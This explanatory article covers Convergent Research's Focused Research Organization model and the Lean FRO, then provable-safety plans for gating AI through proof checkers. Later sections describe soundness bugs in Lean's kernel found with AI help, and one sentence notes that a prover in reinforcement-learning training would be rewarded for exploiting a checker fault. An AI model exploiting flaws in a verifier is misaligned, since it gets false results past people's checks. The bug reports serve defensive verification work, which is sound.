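# Convergent Research and the Focused Research Organization model, including the Lean FRO

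## What a Focused Research Organization is, and how Convergent Research creates one

A Focused Research Organization (FRO) is a nonprofit team that operates like a start-up for a limited term and builds one defined public tool, dataset or system for a scientific field. Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a US nonprofit, in 2021 to create FROs. It has launched about a dozen, in fields from brain mapping to ocean chemistry. One of them, the Lean FRO, maintains a proof assistant, which is software in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. AI systems now write many of the proofs it checks, and Convergent's founders hope that the same methods will make software more secure.

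Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025) give the usual size, duration and budget of an FRO in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, an account of Convergent's first four years. They looked for work that 10 to 30 full-time employees could finish in three to seven years for $20–50 million, though these figures are guides more than rules. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, the founders' summary of the idea, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, gives a budget of $20–100 million and a term of about five years.

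The product has to be a public good, meaning that many people can use it but its maker cannot easily capture its value as profit. The founders' example is cheap DNA sequencing. Over two decades, the cost of sequencing a million base pairs fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny, and biologists used the cheap data in ways the toolmakers had never planned, such as identifying species from samples of air and water. That fall came from a lucky mixture of a government megaproject, academic discovery and industrial invention, whereas an FRO tries to produce a smaller gain of the same kind on purpose.

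### Why other institutions leave the gap

The Parallel Squared Technology Institute, a Convergent FRO, aims to make single-cell proteomics (measuring the proteins in individual cells) a hundred times cheaper. A university lab could well invent a cheaper method, but making it reliable enough for outsiders to use would require engineers at industry wages and long stretches of work that yields no papers. Convergent Research's *Get involved*, a page of guidance for would-be founders, describes both as hard to arrange in academia. Academic scientists advance on individual credit, so they would publish the proof of concept and then start on the next paper. The lab would also run short of money, since *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020) estimates that an FRO needs roughly ten times what a typical academic grant provides.

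A start-up can hire the engineers, but its investors need it to own something that customers will pay for. If it gave the method away, it would earn nothing from the laboratories that benefit. Keeping the method proprietary would probably lead it to narrow its work to the few customers with large budgets, and the rest of the field would continue as before.

Governments have built public goods through megaprojects such as the Human Genome Project, but Marblestone and colleagues call these rare one-offs. Each needs a coalition of officials and legislators, which a $30 million problem seldom attracts. In 2020 Rodriques and Marblestone complained that any FRO-like body in the United States needed the approval of Congress. Agencies like DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, move faster, but they usually split a programme into sub-projects for teams at existing universities and firms,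 so no single employer is in charge of the whole system.

Jordi Cabana thinks this argument overlooks the US National Labs. In Recht, Reinhardt and Cabana (2026), in *Debate*, he argues that the labs already have the job of doing research too complex for a single grant and too public-spirited for a company. Dan Recht and Ben Reinhardt answer that in practice the labs do academic-style science, run huge facilities and handle secret work, and that US law caps their self-directed research at about 6% of their budgets. That capped spending still came to about $1 billion in 2025, more than twice what Convergent has ever raised, so the case for new organizations has to rest on management rather than a shortage of money. It depends on whether a National Lab, which answers to a contractor and several offices of the Department of Energy, could quickly assemble thirty people to work on one tool and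 let them work without interference.

### From a thesis chapter to a nonprofit

The idea came from brain-mapping research. Marblestone joined Ed Boyden's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014, and Sam Rodriques and Andrew Payne were doctoral students there. According to MIT (2025), members of the group had tried to start large brain-mapping projects and found little support for medium-sized engineering teams. Rodriques devoted the last chapter of his 2019 thesis to proposing a new kind of organization. Through MIT they also met Tom Kalil, then US deputy director for technology and innovation. In 2020 Marblestone took a fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy think tank, and worked with Kalil. Marblestone interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields and heard about the same lack of support.

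Rodriques and Marblestone published their memo that September, addressed to the next US administration. They asked for 16 FROs over four years, at a total cost of about $1 billion, with programme managers rather than peer review committees choosing the projects. The federal government did not adopt the plan. Daniel Correa, who championed the memo at the time and now heads FAS, recalls in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) that federal agencies were not ready until philanthropists had answered some basic questions.

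Philanthropists were quicker to provide money, and Marblestone, Kalil and Gamick used the first donations to launch Convergent. According to the National Academies, Gamick had been the first operations hire at the brain-implant company Neuralink and had led the scale-up of COVID-19 test production at Curative in the first weeks of the pandemic. Schmidt Futures (2021), the philanthropic venture of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced Convergent in October 2021 together with its first two FROs, E11 Bio and Cultivarium.

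Convergent has since secured almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions, according to Convergent Research's *About us*. That averages about $33 million for each of a dozen organizations, before subtracting Convergent's own costs. The donors include the Schmidts, the hedge-fund founder Ken Griffin, the Wellcome Trust, and a few public agencies. They also include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund a good deal of AI safety research. The published list doesn't include amounts or projects, so it isn't evidence that either funder backed Convergent for the sake of AI safety.

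### From a missing capability to a launched team

Convergent's staff begin with what they call roadmapping: they hold workshops, commission white papers, hire fellows and ask scientists what is holding their field back. The founders found that researchers rarely develop ideas for FRO-sized projects unprompted, because ordinary funders wouldn't pay for them and the researchers have experiments to do. Staff add what they learn to the Gap Map, Convergent's public list of missing scientific capabilities and projects that might supply them. Marblestone called the map "incomplete and preliminary" in FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview from December 2025. He and his colleagues guess that 100 to 200 gaps suited to FROs exist.

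Scientists can also send in ideas unprompted. Either way, staff then ask whether the problem is "FRO-shaped", and they decide largely by elimination:

- If a lab could do the work with a bigger grant, it should.
- If a start-up could do it without bending the mission, it should, since there is far more venture capital in the world than charitable money for science.
- Twenty brilliant people following their own curiosity in one building do not make an FRO, because nothing they do requires them to work as a team.
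- A direct assault on a field's most famous problem is usually wrong too. Convergent prefers the unglamorous instrument that would help everybody else attack it.

Convergent has also turned down three or four candidates because it judged their possible harm to society too great.

A proposal that passes this stage still needs a donor, because Convergent does not fund FROs itself. Staff first look for interested donors in their network. Once they find a likely funder, the founding team writes a long technical proposal with milestones and a plan for handing on the results, and outside experts review it. A gift of $10 million or more can anchor a new organization. Smaller donors can join from $1 million and make their payments conditional on progress. In Britain, prospective founders have gone through a six-month residency before launch.

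After launch, the FRO has its own chief executive but remains a subsidiary of Convergent. Convergent takes seats on the board, deals with funders, helps to transfer technology and provides some personnel services. Metascience's *Anastasia Gamick* lists her as a board member of at least five FROs. Convergent can also push for a change of strategy or help to replace executives.

Each team has to think about its exit from the start. The founders sort the possible exits by web suffix: a ".org" is a permanent foundation, a ".gov" is a state-supported service, and a ".com" is a company. In every case, academics and nonprofits keep free use of the technology for research. The 2020 memo allowed renewal only in exceptional cases, to stop FROs from drifting and growing old like other institutions. Rodriques has since relaxed this position, and says an FRO can run for three years or seven, or take on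 three projects instead of one, if the mission demands it. A fixed end makes it harder to maintain what a team builds. A dataset can stay on a server for years with little attention, but software and instruments need upkeep for as long as anyone uses them. A team that has built something popular will disband just as demand for upkeep peaks, so somebody else has to take over.

### What the founders changed after four years

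The biggest revision was to milestones. Early FRO proposals copied DARPA's contracts, with specific numerical targets set years ahead, but teams could not predict the right targets that early. Marblestone and colleagues now recommend a fixed long-term aim, which they call a North Star, and specific intermediate goals that can be revised. Near-term plans change several times a year. At some decision points, a team still tests the premise of the whole project and may abandon it.

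Letting a team revise its goals as it works seems like good management, but it makes an FRO harder for outsiders to judge. Rodriques and Marblestone had promised the government quantitative metrics and clear end-points. If a team can change its goals, a donor or taxpayer will struggle to tell a wise change from a missed target. Convergent tries to solve this by acting as "mission control" and holding teams to the most important milestones, although its own reputation depends on those teams doing well.

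Recruiting good scientists to jobs with neither tenure nor equity proved easier than the founders had feared, although large technology companies still outbid FROs for some engineers. Scientists needed more help with management than expected, so Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires from industry. Raising extra money in mid-project was especially hard, so Convergent tries to secure most of the budget at the outset. It would also like a way to start small and find out whether a full-sized FRO is practical. It tells teams to go beyond a working prototype and produce a tool or dataset that has active users.

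### The portfolio

Marblestone and colleagues listed the results below in autumn 2025, except for CHI-FRO's. CHI-FRO was not yet on their list, so its entry comes from Convergent Research's *FRO portfolio*.

| Organization | Aim | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivarium | Let scientists culture and engineer any microbe | Software that predicts growth recipes from genomes; a tool for recording lab techniques |
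| [C]Worthy | Quantify carbon capture in the ocean | Software and atlases on the efficiency of removal methods |
| Parallel Squared | Make single-cell proteomics 100 times cheaper and more accurate | More than 27-fold multiplexing (samples analysed together) |
| EvE Bio | Map which human proteins existing drugs act on | Largest public dataset of interactions between approved small-molecule drugs and human receptors |
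| Imprint | Trace histories of chronic disease in immune memory cells | A probabilistic model of how B cells differentiate |
| Dragonfly | Build a telescope to map faint atomic matter and dark matter | First light on a prototype |
| E11 Bio | Make brain-circuit maps easier to produce and proofread | Methods that combine tissue expansion, many-colour labels and machine learning |
| Forest Neurotech | Image and modulate the brain with ultrasound | First human functional brain imaging with ultrasound on a chip |
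| Lean FRO | Build infrastructure for formalized mathematics | Software used in AI systems' medal-level results at the 2024 and 2025 Mathematical Olympiads |
| CHI-FRO | Build standard machine-executable models of the human mind | None listed in 2025 |

Most of these are things a team has made or released. The founders judge success by active use, but only the Lean entry names outside users who achieved something with the product. This may be because several of the organizations are young.

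Later accounts also make a larger claim about the proteomics result. Marblestone and colleagues reported 27-fold multiplexing, meaning more samples in one run. In the FAS interview this became a 27-fold improvement in "cost-performance", and Correa writes of a 27-fold reduction in cost. Running more samples at once should lower the cost of each, but preparing samples and analysing the data also cost money, so the total cost per sample may not fall 27-fold.

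### Governments take up the model

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, paid for the founder residency. Convergent reviewed nearly 100 applications and chose five teams, whose ideas ranged from sharing environmental data to hardware-based systems for governing AI. In April 2026 Convergent Research (2026) announced the two resulting FROs, Meridial and Echo Labs, which are to build infrastructure for mapping connections in living brains and for "ecological intelligence". BriefGlance's *UK Unveils New Frontier for Science with ARIA-Backed Research Hubs* (2026) puts ARIA's backing at a combined £21 million. An even split would give each about £10.5 million, well below the usual $20 million minimum unless other donors contribute.

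The American programme is much larger and draws on a wider mix of ideas. Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that the government fund independent labs, or "X-Labs", at $10–50 million a year each. The institute's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* divides the awards into four types. X01 would fund institutes of basic science, and X02 would fund focused nonprofits that build tools, which are similar to FROs. X03 would fund organizations that, like Convergent, find and support other teams, and X04 would provide planning grants.

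The National Science Foundation (NSF) previewed its version in December 2025 as Tech Labs, with up to $1 billion in funding. In May 2026 it relaunched the programme as X-Labs, with $1.5 billion over ten years. Ruiz (2026) interviewed the officials in charge on 1 December for *A New Model for Science Funding*. Adam Russell, who runs the programme, had followed the discussion since the early days of FROs and liked the idea of betting on teams rather than projects. Each chosen team first gets about nine months to make some technical progress and work out what kind of lab it should be. Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’* gives $1.5 million for this phase, then $10–50 million a year for two or three years, whereas IEEE Spectrum's *NSF Experiments With New Kind of Science Funding* gives up to $50 million in total for the second phase.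 According to R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*, the first phase was due to start in December 2026, so X-Labs has no results yet.

X-Labs are organized like FROs but are meant to produce something different. NSF wants teams to go beyond "traditional research outputs (e.g., publications and datasets)" and develop "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment". Several FROs exist to produce open datasets, and Convergent tells founders with a viable start-up idea to start a company instead. The two aims can overlap, since FROs may license technology or spin out companies, and a new microscope can both serve science and sell well. They conflict when free release would help a field most but ownership would attract the most investment. In the FAS interview, Rodriques advised NSF to support work even if it is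 "deeply pre-commercial or open source", arguing that many other programmes already promote commercialization.

Much of the anger about X-Labs concerns the budget. Neal Lane, a former director of NSF, called the programme a "terrible idea" and accused the Trump administration of cutting basic research to pay for an experiment. Physics World reported that other NSF directorates could lose as much as 30%. Correa says this is wrong because the money belongs to the directorate that runs X-Labs and comes to about 2% of NSF's budget. The suspicion has some basis, though, since rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, an early version of Watney's plan, proposed to pay for the labs "through reallocated" NSF, health and energy research budgets.

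### Objections to the model itself

Almost everything known about what FROs have achieved comes from FROs, Convergent or their allies. Correa, defending X-Labs, cites the same drug map, ocean atlas and proteomics figure as Marblestone. Independent evaluation is scarce. The University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025) announced a study of the first British cohort, but the researchers are working in partnership with Convergent UK and studying how the organizations get started and what policy should change. One policy specialist told IEEE Spectrum, "We don't have great evidence comparing how different funding mechanisms perform," and described X-Labs as a chance to get some.

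Even a perfect record of outputs would not show what would have happened without the FROs. Marblestone told MIT that "no other entity could have released these tools". He may be right about some of them, but it is a strong claim to make about all of them. Lean, at least, fits it poorly, because it existed before its FRO and Convergent picked it out during roadmapping because it was already a useful platform. The Lean FRO can take credit only for the difference that full-time engineers made. To measure such a difference, someone would have to follow similar projects that Convergent considered and could not fund, and nobody seems to have done so.

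Of the objections to the model, the founders most readily concede its dependence on donors. Rodriques described the present system as "somewhat ad hoc" matchmaking between goals, teams and philanthropists. With perhaps 100 to 200 gaps and about a dozen launches, donors' tastes strongly influence which gaps get filled, and a project can pass every scientific test and still wait for a donor. He proposes open federal calls with funding available for the projects selected. That would make the process more predictable, but a government has its own preferences, as X-Labs show.

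Pacheco-Torgal (2026) summarizes an essay in *Science* by Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT. Azoulay accepts that grants are bureaucratic and conservative, but he expects block-funded institutes to develop hierarchies and patronage of their own, whereas grants let scientists move and support the training of graduate students. His concern about power applies less to a single FRO, which is small and supposed to end, than to Convergent, which has no end date and sits on the boards of the teams it launches. In 2025, Convergent's founders knew of no other organization dedicated to creating FROs. They say that they would welcome others, and Bind Research in Britain has started without them.

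Marblestone wants people to judge FROs over a period closer to ten years, and to count the companies, partnerships and larger programmes that follow as well as the tools. By that standard, the two FROs that began in 2021 should be judged around 2031. Their original terms end well before then, so donors will have to decide what to keep funding before those results are in.

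## The Lean FRO and its proof assistant

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant. The Lean FRO took it over in 2023, and its job is to make Lean faster, easier to use and better at finding proofs.

### How Lean checks a proof

The Lean FRO's home page includes this claim about integers x and y:

If 27 ≤ 11x + 13y ≤ 45 and −10 ≤ 7x − 9y, then 7x − 9y > 4.

A user, human or AI, types the claim as a formal statement and then must supply a proof. Most people type the word "by" and then a series of tactics, which are commands that search for a proof or part of one, rather than write the proof out in Lean's underlying logic. A side panel shows what remains to prove. Here a single tactic, grind, completes the proof.

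The claim is false for fractions. If x and y are both 1.5, the two expressions come to 36 and −3, which meets the conditions but not the conclusion. Any proof therefore has to use the fact that x and y are integers. By hand, one can suppose the conclusion is false, so that 7x − 9y is at most 4, and look for a contradiction. Nine times the first expression plus thirteen times the second is 190x, which must then lie between 113 and 457, so x is 1 or 2. Seven times the first minus eleven times the second is 190y, which must lie between 145 and 425, so y is also 1 or 2. That leaves four pairs, and each breaks a bound:

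| x, y | 11x + 13y (must be 27 to 45) | 7x − 9y (must be −10 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 24, too low | −2 |
| 1, 2 | 37 | −11, too low |
| 2, 1 | 35 | 5, too high |
| 2, 2 | 48, too high | −4 |

Grind also starts by assuming the opposite of what it has to prove, but its method is more general. The Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic* compares it to a shared whiteboard where several specialized solvers read the known facts and add new ones until they reach a contradiction. The solver for integers, cutsat, assigns a value to one variable at a time. When no value for the next variable fits, it derives a new constraint that rules out the earlier choice, and tries again. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Linear Integer Arithmetic*, this procedure can settle any linear integer problem, though the search may become very long. Cutsat treats x·x as an unknown unrelated to x, so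 it cannot prove even that a square is never negative.

Once grind has its contradiction, it writes a complete proof and passes it to the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks whether a finished proof is valid. In Lean, a statement is a type, like "integer" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of grind's object and compares it with the type the user stated. It does no searching, and the check doesn't depend on how the proof was found. A bug in grind can therefore waste a user's time but can't get a false theorem past a sound kernel, as the Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* explains. Lean's inventor, Leonardo de Moura, estimates in The Peterman Post's 2026 interview *Creator of Lean* that a high-performance kernel is about 5,000 lines of code. Even a program that small can have soundness bugs, and some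 were found in 2026.

### From Microsoft to a nonprofit

De Moura was already known for Z3, a program that checks whether logical and arithmetic constraints can hold at once. Engineers used Z3 to verify software, but a small edit to a program could make a proof fail, and Z3's reasoning was hard to inspect. He started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 to combine automatic search with proofs that people build step by step. Grind, which he wrote with Kim Morrison of the FRO, brings techniques from solvers like Z3 into Lean and produces a proof that the kernel can check.

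In 2017 Mario Carneiro, then a graduate student, and Johannes Hölzl moved Lean's mathematical files into a separate community library, Mathlib. Anyone proving a theorem in Lean can cite a result from Mathlib instead of proving it again. The library had 1.56 million lines of code in June 2024. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports 2.5 million lines, nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors.

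This success strained the arrangement at Microsoft. In *The Making of Lean*, de Moura (2025) recalls being the only person working full-time on Lean, which was a research project and never a Microsoft product. Users wanted fixes faster than he could supply them, and some threatened to start a rival version. He made the code of the next version, Lean 4, private for about three years, while a volunteer, Gabriel Ebner, maintained the old version.

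Lean's prospects improved when a team led by Johan Commelin used it to check a difficult proof by the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who had doubts about it. In early 2022, Microsoft agreed to fund new posts. Later that year, after OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Microsoft's leaders and the economy weakened, the company cancelled the post meant for Sebastian Ullrich, de Moura's closest collaborator. De Moura left for Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2023, and he and Ullrich launched the Lean FRO that July.

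Lean suited the FRO model because it had many users but no owner with a reason to pay for its development. Microsoft had given the software away, and most of the mathematicians who relied on it could not fund a team of engineers.

### Binary numbers and everyday tools

Computers usually store numbers in a fixed number of binary digits, and this breaks familiar rules. With eight digits the largest number is 255, and adding one to it gives zero, so "x + 1 is greater than x" is false. The tactic bv_decide settles questions of this kind in several steps, which the Lean FRO's technical documentation sets out:

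1. It supposes the opposite of the goal and translates the arithmetic into logical operations on single digits. This produces a large puzzle in which every unknown is true or false.
2. It passes the puzzle to an outside program, CaDiCaL, which searches for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample to the original claim, such as x = 255 here.
3. If there is no solution, CaDiCaL writes a certificate, a list of steps showing why none exists.
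4. A checker, which the developers have proved correct in Lean, verifies the certificate.

Users don't have to trust CaDiCaL, because the checker would reject a faulty certificate at the last step. But the checker runs as compiled code outside the kernel, and Lean then adds its result as an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Users of bv_decide therefore have to trust Lean's compiler and parts of its standard library as well as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls such uses "generally trustworthy". Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each of these computations, so listing a theorem's axioms shows where it depends on compiled code. Grind doesn't require this additional trust in compiled code.

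Much of the FRO's other work is on the tools and libraries that programmers expect from any mature language. Lake builds projects, and Reservoir is a public registry of Lean packages that tracks which versions work together. The standard library provides basic data types and proofs about them. Verso produces web pages and PDFs from documents that mix text and Lean code, and the FRO used it to write Lean's reference manual.

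### The roadmaps and the results

The Lean FRO publishes its plans, so outsiders can compare them with what followed. The table draws on its first three roadmaps and on later accounts of the work, including *Report from the FRO*, a talk by one of its engineers (Breitner, 2025).

| Item | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir and Verso | Year 1 (to July 2024) | Launched in year 1 |
| Reference manual | Year 1 | Unfinished after year 1; available by October 2025 |
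| bv_decide in Lean itself | Year 2 (to July 2025) | Merged in August 2024 |
| Grind | Year 2 | Released in August 2025 |
| New code generator | Year 2, if time allowed | In use by August 2025 |
| Standard library 1.0, release candidate | July 2026 | Basic modules still not stable in September 2026 |
| Code formatter | Year 1, then year 3 | Now planned for the period to February 2027 |
| Debugger | Start in year 2 or 3 | Shelved |

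The proof tools arrived roughly on time, while some conveniences that ordinary programmers expect came late or not at all. Those priorities make sense for a proof assistant, but they hinder the FRO's aim of making Lean a general tool for software.

The FRO also set itself five measures of progress. In its first-year review, it reported that monthly users were up 49%, university courses 89% and packages 372%. To measure how much work a proof takes, it chose the ratio of a Lean proof's length to that of the prose version. This ratio was often above 20, and the first roadmap set a target of at most five. A year later the team reported that it could not calculate the ratio reliably and was looking for a replacement. The other figures mostly measure popularity, which would probably have grown somewhat without the FRO. The Lean FRO said in a talk that Lean had more than 250,000 installations by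 June 2026. That figure adds installations from two marketplaces for editor extensions, so it may count some people twice and include others who no longer use Lean.

### AI systems as users

Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train AlphaProof, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean. In this kind of training, the system receives a formal statement and proposes a tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns what is left to prove, and the system proposes another. If the kernel accepts the finished proof, training makes the choices that led to it more likely. Failed attempts earn no reward, however persuasive, though a trick that exploited a fault in the checker would. Because Lean checks the proofs, the system can practise on far more problems than people could grade.

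AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, de Moura counted three gold-level results by AI systems and one silver. Two of the systems, from ByteDance and the start-up Harmonic, worked in Lean, while the other two, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote ordinary prose. AI systems could therefore reach gold without a proof assistant, and the case for Lean came to depend more on checking long arguments that few people have time to read.

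De Moura told The Peterman Post that Olympiad problems have since become shorthand for easy ones. In 2026 OpenAI announced a prose proof about the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Morrison posted a public challenge to formalize the proof, which the FRO expected to take experts months by hand. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI produced a Lean proof of about a million lines in roughly two weeks. In September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines, about five times the size of Mathlib. Smaller groups use AI provers too. Students at the University of Washington's Math AI Lab have used Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, to formalize textbook mathematics for Mathlib.

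The FRO now designs its tools for AI agents as well as people. Its engineers argue that better tactics help AI provers, because a one-step proof using the grind tactic is easier to find than a fifty-step proof, and short proofs make better training data. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes a test in which ten agents built a small programming language in a weekend and proved 52 theorems about it. De Moura wrote none of the code. When one agent got stuck, he told it to read the documentation for grind, and it did.

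In its latest roadmap, for September 2026 to February 2027, the Lean FRO counts AI-generated proofs as a major source of use for grind and bv_decide. It promises clearer error messages for agents and a finished version of lean-beam, the software agents use to work with Lean. It also plans a simple command, lake check, that rechecks a project with the official kernel or independent ones.

This roadmap covers six months instead of a year because, the team writes, "our field is changing too quickly to commit to a plan a year ahead." The FRO also decided against building a debugger, which would let users pause a program and inspect it line by line. Users had asked for one for years, and some were disappointed when the third roadmap left it out (forum thread *Discussion*, Rothgang, 2025). The FRO argues that AI agents are already good at isolating bugs and suggesting fixes, so a debugger would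 take scarce compiler engineers away from more useful work. This is sensible if most people who program in Lean have a capable agent. Those who can't afford one will have to keep printing values to see what their programs are doing.

### Tau Ceti, Hex and Palomar

The FRO now runs three AI projects of its own. The most ambitious is Tau Ceti, a library of mathematics written entirely by AI. The FRO is developing it with the Mathlib Initiative, a separate body that supports Mathlib. Mathematicians write roadmaps of what the library should contain, and AI agents write the definitions and proofs. Other AI systems then review each contribution against human-written rules. The founders want one open library to hold much of the formalization that AI companies and researchers are doing anyway.

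The kernel can check Tau Ceti's proofs but not whether its definitions capture what mathematicians mean. For example, a theorem about all numbers that are both even and odd can have a valid proof but is empty because no such numbers exist. The reviewing systems therefore have instructions to look for empty statements and wrong definitions. According to Tau Ceti's own description, AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first, and its founders expect trust to grow as people prove further results from them. The founders will not submit the library's contents to Mathlib, though Mathlib's contributors may adapt them. Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code, and the founders say they "don't really have a budget" even for initial reviews.

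Hex is a family of programs for computational algebra. People write the specifications, and AI agents write the programs and prove that they meet the specifications. The FRO considers the results competitive with the best unverified software, but its roadmap includes no measurements. Palomar is a public registry of results that Lean has verified. For each result, it records a fixed version of the source and publishes the exact statement, the libraries it relies on and reviewers' comments. Of the three, Palomar is the closest to a classic FRO product, because AI companies can announce their own verified proofs but have little reason to run a neutral record of everyone's.

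### Money, and the end of the term

The FRO hired 11 people in its first year and had 20 engineers by June 2026. Its first donors were Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin, and Founders Pledge joined within a year. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $5 million to the FRO and another $5 million to start the Mathlib Initiative. More recent sponsors and partners include Amazon, Harmonic and the Beneficial AI Foundation.

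The FRO does not seem to publish an annual budget. If each engineer costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, the team costs about $5 million a year, and Gerko's gift would last about a year. Five years at that rate would cost about $25 million, near the bottom of the usual $20–50 million range for an FRO. Even this is hard to raise, and *Asking the Right Question* (April 2026), an essay on formal methods hosted by Stanford's computer science department, described the FRO as "fighting to stay funded".

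XTX Markets also supports the AI for Math Fund, which it set up with Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs funds for donors. When the fund opened in December 2024, Morrison (2024), in *AI for Math fund*, urged it to pay for practical tools that many people would use. In *AI for Math fund projects*, Morrison (2025) counted 17 grants that mention Lean in their summaries, out of the fund's first 29. These grants pay for work that uses or extends Lean, so they bring it more users but don't necessarily pay for its upkeep. With this fund, Gerko and the firm he founded back three separate sources of money for Lean and related work, all of which could shrink together.

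Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* describes a five-year mission that began in July 2023, so it is due to end in mid-2028, but the work has no natural end. Between its launch and December 2025, the FRO put out 25 releases, about one every five weeks, and merged more than 7,000 changes. An update to Lean can break proofs in Mathlib, and a fault in the kernel needs experts at short notice. AI may reduce some of this work. De Moura recently had an AI system rewrite proofs he had not written and did not understand, so he could change a feature they used. But AI also produces libraries several times the size of Mathlib, and someone has to keep Lean fast enough to check them.

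The first two roadmaps proposed turning the FRO into a foundation like those behind the Rust programming language and the Linux operating system, which collect fees from companies that depend on the software while keeping it free. AWS, Google, Microsoft and Harmonic are plausible members. AWS already employs de Moura, the FRO's chief architect, as a vice-president, according to Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*. Each company would benefit even if only the others paid, but the fees are small for firms of this size, and the failure of a tool they use to check proofs would cost them far more. It may be harder to decide whose needs come first, since the companies care most about software and AI, while volunteer mathematicians built the library that made Lean popular.

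The FRO's mission statement still lists "long-term self-sustainability" as a goal, but neither of its two most recent roadmaps mentions a foundation. The current roadmap ends in February 2027, which leaves the FRO about 17 months to find the members and decide how they would govern Lean.

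## What a Lean proof can guarantee about software and AI

Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement. Researchers in a field called provable safety want to use checks like this to guarantee mathematically, relative to a stated model of the world, that an AI system will not cause specified harms.

### The provable-safety proposal

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. It argues that however intelligent an AI becomes, it "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood", so people can use its work if a trusted program has checked a proof that the work is safe. Humans would decide what needs proving, and AI could write the code and the proof but not the checker. Powerful hardware would run only programs with a valid proof, and a DNA synthesis machine would not start without one. Tegmark and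 Omohundro expected that most programs deployed this way would not be neural networks, whose workings are too messy to verify. Instead, other AI tools would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader version with three parts. One of their examples is an AI system that translates programs from the language C into Rust:

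- The world model describes how the system's output affects its surroundings. Here it covers the inputs a program may receive and what an attacker can do.
- The safety specification defines acceptable results. The new program must behave like the old one and be free of certain kinds of security flaw.
- The verifier checks the evidence that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

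The guarantee can be a probability, since the world model may be wrong. If a proof covers n steps and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the system meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A flawless proof covering 1,000 steps therefore guarantees only about a 37% chance of meeting the specification if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

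Lean could serve as the verifier when the evidence is a complete proof. People can also write specifications and world models in Lean, but the kernel can't check whether they describe reality.

ARIA, the British agency that funded Convergent's founder residency, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. ARIA first planned to show that AI could do useful work in areas like energy under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled a competition to develop specialized AI for this purpose because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to have most of the necessary abilities soon.

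Nora Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million saved into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann argues that today's proof software was designed for people and that large teams of AI agents need something new, so the programme may not end up relying on Lean.

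### Faults in the checker

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug in the kernel.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report and released it the same day. The kernel had skipped a check on one part of certain nested data types, according to de Moura's account, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The rules of Lean's logic were sound, but the program that applied them had a mistake.

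The false proof also got past an outdated version of nanoda, a second checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug that the proof also exploited. A fix for that bug had come out a week earlier. Kumar thinks this timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for these data types was adapted from the official version.

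People using AI found several more faults that summer. The table draws on Lean's July and August 2026 release notes.

| Fixed | Where the fault lay | Found by | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel, when a malicious program ran in the same process | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator, the recommended tool for untrusted proofs, was unaffected |
| 28 July | Kernel's checks on nested data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI | Up-to-date nanoda was unaffected |
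| 21 August | Kernel's record of earlier comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Nanoda rejected the false proofs |
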